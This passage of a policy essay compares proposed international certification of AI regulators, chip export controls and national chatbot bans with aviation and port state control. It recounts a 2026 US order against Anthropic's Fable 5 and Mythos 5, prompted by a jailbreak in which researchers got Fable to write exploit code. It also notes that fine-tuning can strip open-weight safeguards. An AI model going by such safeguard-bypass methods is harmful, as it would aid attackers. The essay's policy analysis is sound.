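| To develop and deploy a frontier model | More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Tell the regulator in advance about the training data, methods and hardware; evaluate the risks; guard against copying and forbidden modifications |
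| To operate as an AI firm | Training above a set amount of computing | Show good security and past compliance; follow rules on sharing models |
| To run a data centre | More than 1,000 data-centre chips | Account for all chips bought; refuse unlicensed firms and projects; report customers who train frontier models |

The data centre licence supports the other two, because a firm without a licence would have nowhere to train. It gives regulators much less control after training, since running a finished model takes far less computing than creating one. The first threshold also became outdated quickly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that two models anyone can download, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took about four and five times 10²⁴ FLOP to train, respectively. Trager and colleagues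 expected to adjust the threshold, but regulators could not use a licence to recall a model that people had already downloaded.

### Making enforcement a condition of the certificate

When a government punishes another country for breaking an agreement, its own businesses lose a supplier and perhaps a customer, and the other government may retaliate, as FAA officials feared in 1992. But a safer industry benefits everyone, including governments that did nothing. Each government therefore has a reason to leave enforcement to the others, which economists call the free-rider problem.

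Trager and colleagues suggest that, after a transition period, a country should be certified only if its laws contain the import and export restrictions. A government that kept trading with uncertified countries would then lose its certificate and, with it, access to the certified markets. Enforcement, which normally requires governments to act together, would happen by default, and governments that wanted to avoid it would have to act together to change the rules.

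This mostly shifts the free-rider problem to the decision to withdraw a certificate. The IAIO would still have to decertify a country that didn't enforce the ban. That would be easy if the country were Comoros, but if it were the United States, every other member would know that it was voting to cut off its own supply of American models. Trager and colleagues say only that their mechanism reverses the usual logic "to some extent". They also consider reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear technology. That might persuade those countries to join, but it could also let the members that are hardest to punish influence decisions about punishing them.

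They also warn that the departure of a key country could set off a cascade in which the agreement shrinks back to its voluntary form or collapses. Suppose, for example, that certified countries make up 80 percent of the world's AI market and ban both imports from the rest and exports to them. A member would give up 80 percent of the market for the other 20 by leaving, so it stays. If a country with 30 percent of the market then leaves, the certified group and the outsiders have 50 percent each, and the remaining members have little commercial reason to prefer either group. A member whose main supplier is the country that left will probably follow.

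Port state control is sturdier in this respect. When the Paris MoU lost Russia in 2022, the other members stayed, partly because membership never required them to stop trading with anyone. Their inspectors can still board a ship that has called at a Russian port. The IAIO's stricter version would force members to choose between the agreement and a major trading partner, so it may be better to start with the weaker version, in which each country decides whether to adopt the trade rules. The weaker version would leave the free-rider problem in place, but the agreement could survive its first large defection.

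A notice period could slow a cascade of withdrawals. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months' notice for a treaty that limits the computing power used in training. That is roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre, so remaining members could respond before a rival overtook them. The IAIO could operate without a treaty, which would make it quicker to set up but also easier to leave, since a country might only need to repeal its own import rules.

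### How well the transport comparison holds up

Trager and colleagues point out that the FAA can prohibit airlines from operating in the United States if their home country does not meet ICAO standards. In practice, a Category 2 rating mostly stops a country's airlines from expanding their US service. The IAIO's import ban would be much harsher, so IASA's record of getting governments to reform is weak evidence of whether they would accept the IAIO's terms.

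Shipping is no closer a precedent, since inspectors in Antwerp don't turn a ship away just because it is registered in Cameroon. The nearest precedent is the EU's country-wide airline ban, which has mostly fallen on countries with few or no flights to Europe. Even under that ban, a safe airline can earn an exemption. Trager and colleagues mention certifying individual firms only as something countries could add, so by default a careful AI company in an uncertified country could not escape the restrictions through its own conduct, just as Mexico's airlines could not in 2021.

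A freeze might suit AI better than a ban. Certified countries would let an uncertified country's current products stay on sale and bar only new models, which would give their own businesses time to find other suppliers. The uncertified country would still come under pressure within months, because an AI company that can't sell its next model abroad will soon be offering an obsolete one, while an airline can survive for years on its existing routes.

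As evidence that such systems work, Trager and colleagues note that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. The accident rate per passenger therefore fell much further than the two counts suggest. But aircraft, engines, navigation and pilot training all improved over those 75 years, and for most of that time neither of the main access conditions existed, since the FAA's assessments began in 1991 and the EU's list in 2006. The figures support the long effort to set common standards, but they can't show what was gained by shutting airlines out.

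The FATF figures are more relevant, since they concern governments' behaviour. According to Trager and colleagues, 76 percent of countries complied with its 40 recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012. They acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether money laundering also fell. They also cite a 2022 study by Hoffman and colleagues, which found that most international treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, but that trade and finance treaties did better. This study is probably their best evidence, although governments may simply find trade and finance easier to agree on.

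### Certifying companies or models

The FAA rates countries partly to save work, since there are far fewer regulators to check than airlines. For frontier AI, an organisation would have fewer companies to certify than countries. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects international rules to concern only five to ten of the largest companies.

Several newer proposals focus on companies or their products. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) proposes certifying AI systems and giving certified ones easier access to foreign markets. A United Nations University article on companies that seek out weak AI rules recommends that countries recognise one another's core safety standards and make transparency a requirement for market access. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*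 (July 2026) reports that the US industry and administration could soon agree on a regulator modelled on FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that outsiders can verify and independently audit limits on how companies develop and deploy frontier models.

Certifying companies rather than countries is fairer to a good company with a bad government. But it doesn't show foreign countries what else is happening in that company's home country, such as a secret training run in an unlicensed data centre, which only a government can search. Certifying both would work better, roughly as in EU aviation, where EASA assesses each airline but also considers whether its home authority can be trusted. Because there are so few frontier companies, AI regulators could do both checks more easily than EASA can.

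### Inspectors from an international agency

Another alternative is an agency like the IAEA, with its own inspectors in laboratories and data centres. Trager and colleagues raise two main objections. The IAEA refers violations to the UN Security Council, where politics slows decisions, and AI changes too quickly for such delays. Inspectors might also learn trade secrets and carry them to rival countries. Under the IAIO, national regulators would deal with the companies and help keep their trade secrets from other countries. This protection would be incomplete because the people who write the standards need to know what the best models can do and how developers train them.

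Belfield accepts the IAEA model but changes the penalty. His International AI Agency would set standards and, over time, inspect data centres. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would bar exports of large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that the agency hadn't found compliant. He borrows this from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts nuclear exports to countries without IAEA safeguards. His proposal in effect keeps the export restrictions in Trager and colleagues' plan without the import restrictions.

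That makes enforcement much easier. Customs officers wouldn't have to work out which model had helped to design a car. Companies in only five places (the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea) control the crucial steps in making these chips, so few governments would have to take part. A country couldn't escape the restrictions by stockpiling chips, because each generation soon falls behind the next. Belfield concedes that the agreement would encourage smuggling and home-grown chip industries. Large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might also resent a division between countries that are allowed the chips and those that aren't.

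When he wrote the paper in September 2024, he assumed that frontier AI regulation was already US government policy. In January 2025 the new administration revoked the executive order behind much of that policy, and Faveri and colleagues found later that year that no federal law or regulation applied to large language models. The United States has the most influence over chip exports, but it might therefore have failed the proposal's test for receiving chips. Other governments would be unlikely to accept a standard from a country that didn't meet it.

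### Stopping development instead of regulating it

A later proposal, from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would use trade pressure to help prevent superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at every mental task. The United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold at which Trager and colleagues would only require a licence, and monitors those above 10²². Groups of more than 16 top-end chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in monitored facilities. Countries that stayed out of the coalition would face chip export controls and, if necessary, economic sanctions.

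They reject a licensing system on the grounds that "nobody knows how to align advanced AIs to human values", including regulators and standards bodies. If they are right, an IAIO certificate for such systems would resemble an airworthiness certificate from an authority that didn't know why aircraft crash. But the objection applies only to AI that regulators can't evaluate. Without solving alignment, a regulator can check whether a company protects its models against theft or tests whether they can help with biological weapons. An IAIO could start with those requirements and refuse to license anything it couldn't assess, which would make the two plans more similar than they look.

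*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals for AI treaties and rates trade and benefit-sharing as the most promising incentives for joining one. It compares the IAIO to the EU's AI Act, which keeps non-compliant AI systems out of the EU market, and argues that a similar agreement between the United States and China would give other countries a powerful reason to sign. The paper's own draft treaty provides for audits, reporting by cloud companies and pauses for dangerous models, but it doesn't restrict trade with countries that stay outside. Finke assumes that the main consequence of breaking an agreement would be damage to a country's reputation. The history of flags of convenience suggests that reputation alone is a weak restraint on governments that profit from lax rules.

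### What governments and the UN have taken up

No government or UN body appears to have adopted the full plan to certify countries' AI regulation and restrict trade with those that fail. The UN General Assembly has created a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance, according to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). The panel might help governments agree on what a standard should contain, but neither body is tasked with certifying anyone.

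The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, wants a system centred on the UN and objects to export controls, which it says leave less room for cooperation. Its report a year later, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), comes closer to what an IAIO assessor would do. It uses 22 indicators to examine how ready 24 countries are to govern frontier AI, but states that the results are not a ranking. It also calls for coordinated evaluation and verification. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, a co-leader of the programme behind both reports, also co-wrote the IAIO proposal.

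The 2026 results suggest that certification would exclude many countries at first. Most of the 24 countries had reasonable institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30 percent had fairly stable arrangements for tasks such as controlling how companies deploy AI or sharing incident reports. Most of the first countries the FAA assessed also failed, even though ICAO's standards were already decades old. An IAIO would need a long transition period because its founders would otherwise have to start by banning trade with most of the world.

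Relations between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, make a common standard harder to reach. In May 2026 China's vice minister of science and technology promoted Chinese ideas on AI governance at a UN meeting. Wong and Fedasiuk's *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (2026) treats this as a threat to American leadership. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the two countries moving further apart that summer.

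Trager and colleagues thought a club of aligned countries might be an easier way to begin. Friendly governments share information more readily and can agree sooner, but outsiders have less reason to regard the club's rules as legitimate. They had in mind a club with common safety standards, whereas the one Washington is assembling tests whether countries stay out of China's AI framework. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Pax Silica* that a draft American letter warned 35 countries that they couldn't join that framework if they had signed the Pax Silica declaration or a related statement on AI. A country could pass or fail this test regardless of how well it regulates AI. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the American licence requirement for exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026 covered every foreign person worldwide, so it didn't depend on regulation in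 the buyer's country either.

The closest governments have come to the IAIO is a September 2026 statement in which the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and raised the possibility of an international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Testing could provide the agreed standard, and an oversight body could judge who meets it. To turn the standard and the body into an access condition, the 21 governments and the EU would also have to decide what a country loses by staying out. The EU's market would give them leverage over companies that want to sell there, even without the United States or China.

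## Access restrictions already imposed on AI

Governments have already restricted access to AI without waiting for an international certificate. Some block foreign AI services until the provider obeys local law, much as a port state does with ships. The United States, home to most of the leading suppliers, limits exports of advanced chips. For 18 days in June 2026, it also restricted two models made by the AI company Anthropic.

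### Rules for entering the EU and Chinese markets

The EU's AI Act (2024) covers any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, including companies with no office there. Providers must generally keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. A foreign provider must also appoint a representative in the EU. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, must also test and secure the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

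These duties began on 2 August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider ignores the request, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can review the fine. The amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 would mainly delay separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They would not change when the Commission's powers over general-purpose models begin.

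On paper, this is the closest existing match to port state control. The Act sets a standard, someone examines the model, and a provider can regain access to the market by correcting the fault. But the standard is much vaguer than those in shipping conventions. A ship inspector can see whether a fire door closes, while the Act doesn't say how much systemic risk is too much.

China requires permission in advance, as aviation law does. Under its 2023 interim measures on generative AI, a public service that could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. A 2024 technical standard required providers to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and show that at least 90 percent of sampled answers were acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse. If a service from abroad breaks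 the rules, the administration can have it blocked.

The 2024 standard also required providers building on another company's model to use one that the authorities had on file. This kept out foreign models even when a Chinese company would have run them. The tests cover political content along with discrimination and other harms, so a foreign developer could fail for reasons unrelated to safety. Shipping mostly avoids this problem because a ship's flag state has usually signed the convention that inspectors apply.

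### National blocks on chatbots

Several regulators have shut out a particular service under laws that they already had.

| Service | Ground | What the regulator stopped | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Privacy law | Use of Italians' personal data, after which OpenAI closed the service there | After about four weeks |
| DeepSeek in South Korea, 2025 | Privacy law | New downloads of the app | After about ten weeks |
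| Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia, 2026 | Sexualised images of real people without their consent | The chatbot as a whole | After about three weeks in Indonesia and two in Malaysia |

Each provider regained access after making or promising changes. OpenAI gave Italian users clearer privacy information, a way to object to the use of their data in training, and a step to confirm their age. DeepSeek revised its privacy policy for South Korea. X promised new safeguards on images for its chatbot Grok, and Indonesia kept the right to block Grok again.

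South Korea's measure was a freeze much like the FAA's Category 2, since people who already had the app could keep using it. It still got DeepSeek to comply within a few months, which suggests that a regulator doesn't always need a full ban. The changes were modest, however, and a user can get past an age question by giving a false answer.

Italy had less success with DeepSeek. In January 2025 the company told the Italian privacy authority that it didn't operate in Italy and that EU law didn't apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. But DeepSeek had also published its models' weights, the numbers a computer needs to run them, and anyone in Italy could still download those.

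These regulators assessed the product, as port inspectors assess the ship, and none assessed the provider's home government. They acted only after the product was in use.

### Conditions on American chips

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips need an export licence. It issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration. Kharon, a trade-risk research company, describes the rule as a worldwide licensing framework with three tiers of countries. The rule capped the number of AI chips that companies could deploy in each country, according to Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Companies that met high security standards could get easier access, but only those from top-tier countries could get the most generous status. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explained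 that BIS wanted to reward buyers and destinations that accepted safety and security measures.

Part of this resembled an access condition, because a company could improve its position through its own conduct. A country had less control over its tier, which depended mostly on its relations with the United States.

On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the new administration abandoned the rule. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), it argued that the rule would have burdened American companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by putting them in the second tier. BIS promised a replacement. It sent a draft for White House review in February 2026 but withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action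 Plan Final Rule* (2026).

Narrower rules have taken its place. Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse licences to send advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance, if the exporter meets these conditions, among others:

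- American customers must have enough supply, and shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- The buyer must screen its own customers and keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment to confirm that the chips perform as the exporter stated.

The laboratory must have no financial interest in any party to the sale, a safeguard that the Paris MoU also applies to its inspectors. The laboratory measures only how powerful the chip is and doesn't examine what the buyer will train. The government still has discretion to refuse a licence to an exporter that meets every condition.

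BIS also had to close an apparent gap created by its May 2025 announcement. A year later, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, it reminded exporters that Chinese companies' foreign branches still needed licences for advanced chips, under a requirement dating from 2023.

The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, which had gone unenforced for 18 months, and adds two restrictions that Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, because BIS fears that buyers there will pass them on. They also need a licence to send the chips to any country if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries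 under a US arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H200s. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed its writing, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The second restriction aims to stop customers from renting chips abroad that they may not import. This is a sensible fix, because a Chinese company can train a model on chips in Malaysia without importing them.

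The licence requirement for the five countries is harder to defend as a safety rule. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. A Malaysian data centre company needs a licence for chips that an American competitor can receive without one, even if the Malaysian company guards them better. The rule uses the location of a buyer's headquarters as a proxy for its security. Testing each buyer's security instead would give every buyer a reason to improve it.

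### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive use. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public, with safeguards that block hacking requests. The US government had helped test those safeguards before the release.

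Two days later Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told officials that Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak). *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that he raised it on a call about something else and that the officials sent him to the treasury secretary. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted the administration.

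On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both versions down. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had ordered Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to any destination or giving any foreign person access, wherever they were. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter, in which Lutnick also threatened criminal and civil penalties. American export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees too.

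The order left Americans free to use the models, but Anthropic shut them off for everyone. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explained that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Checking passports at login wouldn't have been enough. Many companies build Claude into their own software, so a foreign employee might use the model without opening an Anthropic account (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*).

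### The government's security case

Anthropic had warned that models like Mythos were too dangerous for general release, so a report that ordinary users could reach the same abilities through Fable was bound to alarm officials. In the letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An official told Axios that the administration didn't regard other companies' models as a threat because none surpassed Mythos's level.

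Officials also doubted how carefully Anthropic chose its users. The company first offered Mythos to 12 partners in April. The administration later approved a list of 111 more organisations, and Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 others. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, write that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said that it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company at the government's request. SK Telecom, which some reports named, said there was no basis for linking it with China. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had already used Mythos.

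The two sides disagree about the phone calls. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called the jailbreak minor and refused to fix it. A White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort" after hours of pleading, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything and said that officials had given no details in their first call.

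Outsiders can't tell which account is right. But a company could well play down a fault in a dangerous product, and the government would then need a way to stop it. The executive order President Trump had signed on 2 June offered only a voluntary process, under which developers could give officials access to a model up to 30 days before release. The compulsory power available to the government was export law.

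### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. According to the company, the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. It had turned up a few minor, publicly known flaws, which other available models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that the same standard would stop every company from releasing new models, because no developer can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

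Amazon's researchers had got Fable to write code demonstrating how to exploit one flaw. Anthropic later tested the technique more widely and found that at least eight other models could do the same, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own much weaker Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, who heads the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that defenders ordinarily ask. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

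Anthropic was testing a claim against its own product, and it had shown Moussouris the report. Still, its results are specific enough for others to check, and officials published no test that contradicted them. The public evidence on the jailbreak itself favours Anthropic. However, officials did not have those results on 12 June. A brief suspension while someone ran the tests would have been easier to justify than an order with no end date.

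The suspected Chinese access is a separate matter, and the public evidence on it is inconclusive. Albergotti could not establish which organisation was involved or how it got in, and Anthropic said the White House hadn't mentioned the subject when the two discussed the jailbreak and the controls. If officials mainly feared a leak from Mythos, reviewing the list of organisations that could use it would have been a more direct remedy than taking Fable away from the public.

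### How Anthropic regained access

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington, and talks continued for two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but Fable remained unavailable. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change it at any time, according to *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026).

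Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, citing a new BIS evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his statement. Fable returned worldwide the next day. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to do three things:

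- look for security risks and deal with them before others raise them
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity to the government.

He could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

Anthropic promised officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas that matter for national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials could test both before release. It also promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

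Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The classifier stops Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often, and a weaker model then handles them. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

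The new classifier partly supports both sides. Anthropic built a fix within about two weeks, so officials' demand was achievable if they only wanted this one technique blocked. But according to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer can supply. It isn't clear which change led the government to lift the controls, so another company couldn't tell from this case what it must do.

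### Compared with detaining a ship

| | Ship detained under the Paris MoU | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Published conventions and a published test for detention | Broad export control powers, with no published threshold for a dangerous jailbreak |
| Finding | An inspector's report, which goes to the flag state | An unpublished government assessment |
| What stops | One ship | Two models, in practice for every user |
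| Way back | Repair of the recorded faults | Licence application or negotiation |
| Challenge | Appeal under the port state's law | A customer's lawsuit |

The order took effect faster than most detentions could. Less than five hours after it arrived, nobody outside Anthropic could use the models. Access could be cut off this quickly because both models ran on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. A similar order could not have removed DeepSeek's published weights from other people's computers.

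Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, and neither contains a safety standard for AI models. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows BIS to require licences when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence users in particular countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that BIS had never before used such grounds to require a licence for every foreign person.

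The department also, for the first time, treated a model itself as controlled technology and its use over the internet as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had told companies that remote access to software was not an export if it transferred no technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. The letter's legal basis is much less clear than a port state's right to detain an unsafe ship. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

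No independent body has published a finding either. At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, denied that a phone call had prompted the order and said that it reflected the government's own evaluation of the risk. When a member of Congress asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, which is part of the same department as BIS (S&P Global, 2026). Officials may have had good reasons to keep a working attack secret, but they could still have published a summary or asked outside experts with security clearance to confirm it.

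The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but Kessler said that an order issued by letter, like this one, didn't need their approval. An application by Anthropic to resume exports would therefore have faced a wider review than the order that stopped them. When the government uses an emergency power with such large effects, the three departments should review the decision too, either beforehand or within days.

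Lutnick's letter explained how to apply for a licence, but an application would have gone back to the department that issued the order. The one known court challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, which had built its platform on Fable and has employees in Canada. It sued on 23 June (The Next Web, 2026), arguing that the order went beyond what export control law allows (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). The controls ended a week later. Shipowners' appeals are also often too slow to free a ship, but an owner who wins at least clears the ship's record.

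Other companies seem to have taken the order as a warning. At the government's request, but without an export order, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to partners known to the government. Kessler told Congress that developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary process. The threat of detention influences shipowners in the same way, but shipowners can read the rules beforehand. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

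Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun drafting a scale that could fill part of this gap. The scale would score a jailbreak by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would presumably have scored low on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same work. A shared scale would be useful, but the companies drafting it sell the models it would keep on or off the market. Port states don't let shipowners write the test for detaining ships. Similarly, CAISI or another public body should at least set the score at which the government acts.

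The order was hardest on customers abroad. The owner of a detained ship can pay for repairs to get it released, but a European hospital or bank that relied on Fable had no fault to fix or condition to meet that would restore its access. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and saw it as another reason for the EU to secure AI of its own.

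## What an access condition for AI would need in order to work

Port state control works because it has six things that an access condition for AI would also need: a shared standard, something to inspect, a point of entry that a government can close, a market too valuable to lose, few substitutes, and a lawful basis.

Suppose Canada admits AI only from countries whose regulators hold an international certificate, and a developer in an uncertified country makes a popular model. Canadians can get the model by renting it from a cloud provider in Singapore, downloading its weights and running it on their own machines, or buying Brazilian accounting software that has it built in.

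### A standard that governments share

International standards for AI already exist, and the International Chamber of Commerce's *AI governance and standards* (2025) treats ISO/IEC 42001 as the central one. A company that adopts it must show that it can assess and reduce risks and that it documents its data properly, and independent auditors can check this. Governments also share some broad aims. In September 2026, 21 of them called for mandatory testing.

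But ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages AI and sets no limit on how dangerous a model can be. It resembles the International Safety Management Code, which ship inspectors apply alongside specific rules on fire doors and lifeboats. AI has no equivalent of those specific rules, such as an agreed level of hacking ability above which a model needs special protection. The European Commission has asked European bodies to write their own standards for the AI Act, and the International Chamber of Commerce fears that these will differ slightly from the international ones. The Chamber also concedes that standard-setting is often slow compared with AI development.

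Governments may agree on tests sooner than on rules. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that in July 2026 the British and American AI institutes jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published one set of results. Britain and the United States regulate AI differently, but they agreed on what the model could do. Canada could use the same tests and choose its own pass mark, although other countries would then have less reason to accept its verdict.

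### Something to inspect

The Kimi K3 assessment is also good evidence that outsiders can inspect a model quickly. Moonshot released the model on 16 July, and the institutes published their results a week later. They tested it on 41 recent flaws in V8, a widely used software engine. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, did so on an average of 20. Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network once in ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. Moonshot had promised to publish the weights by 27 July, so a regulator with the power to delay publication would have had the results in time.

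The timing matters because users can change a model after it has been inspected. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes. A shipowner, by contrast, can't copy an inspected ship and remove the safety equipment from the copies. Tests may also miss problems in the original model. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) warned in a joint report that Chinese models can differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary tests may not detect.

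Training is harder to inspect than the finished model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 technical methods by how close they are to working. Regulators could use cloud providers' billing records today. Software can also recognise AI training from power use and network traffic. It was 95 percent accurate in one set of tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Chips that securely count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread.

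For now, compute thresholds like the one in the EU's AI Act depend on figures that developers report themselves. Ansari found that neither the EU, the United States nor Britain had an independent technical way to verify them. This is like a port inspector having to take the master's word for what is in the hold. A regulator can therefore base an access rule on what a model does in tests, but a rule based on how much computing went into the model would be much easier to cheat.

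### Closing the three routes

The Singapore cloud service is the easiest route to close. Canada could order the provider to stop offering the model to Canadian customers, and fine its Canadian business if it refused. The regulator would have to prove that the service reached Canadians and that it ran this developer's model. It could prove the first by opening an account. The second is harder to prove if the provider sells the model under another name, so Canada would need a law requiring providers to record which models they run and for whom.

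American rules already require part of this. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that since November 2026, foreign data centres that serve companies in China, Russia and some other countries have had to identify their end users. A provider with no Canadian business would have less to fear from Canada, and customers whom one provider turns away can try another.

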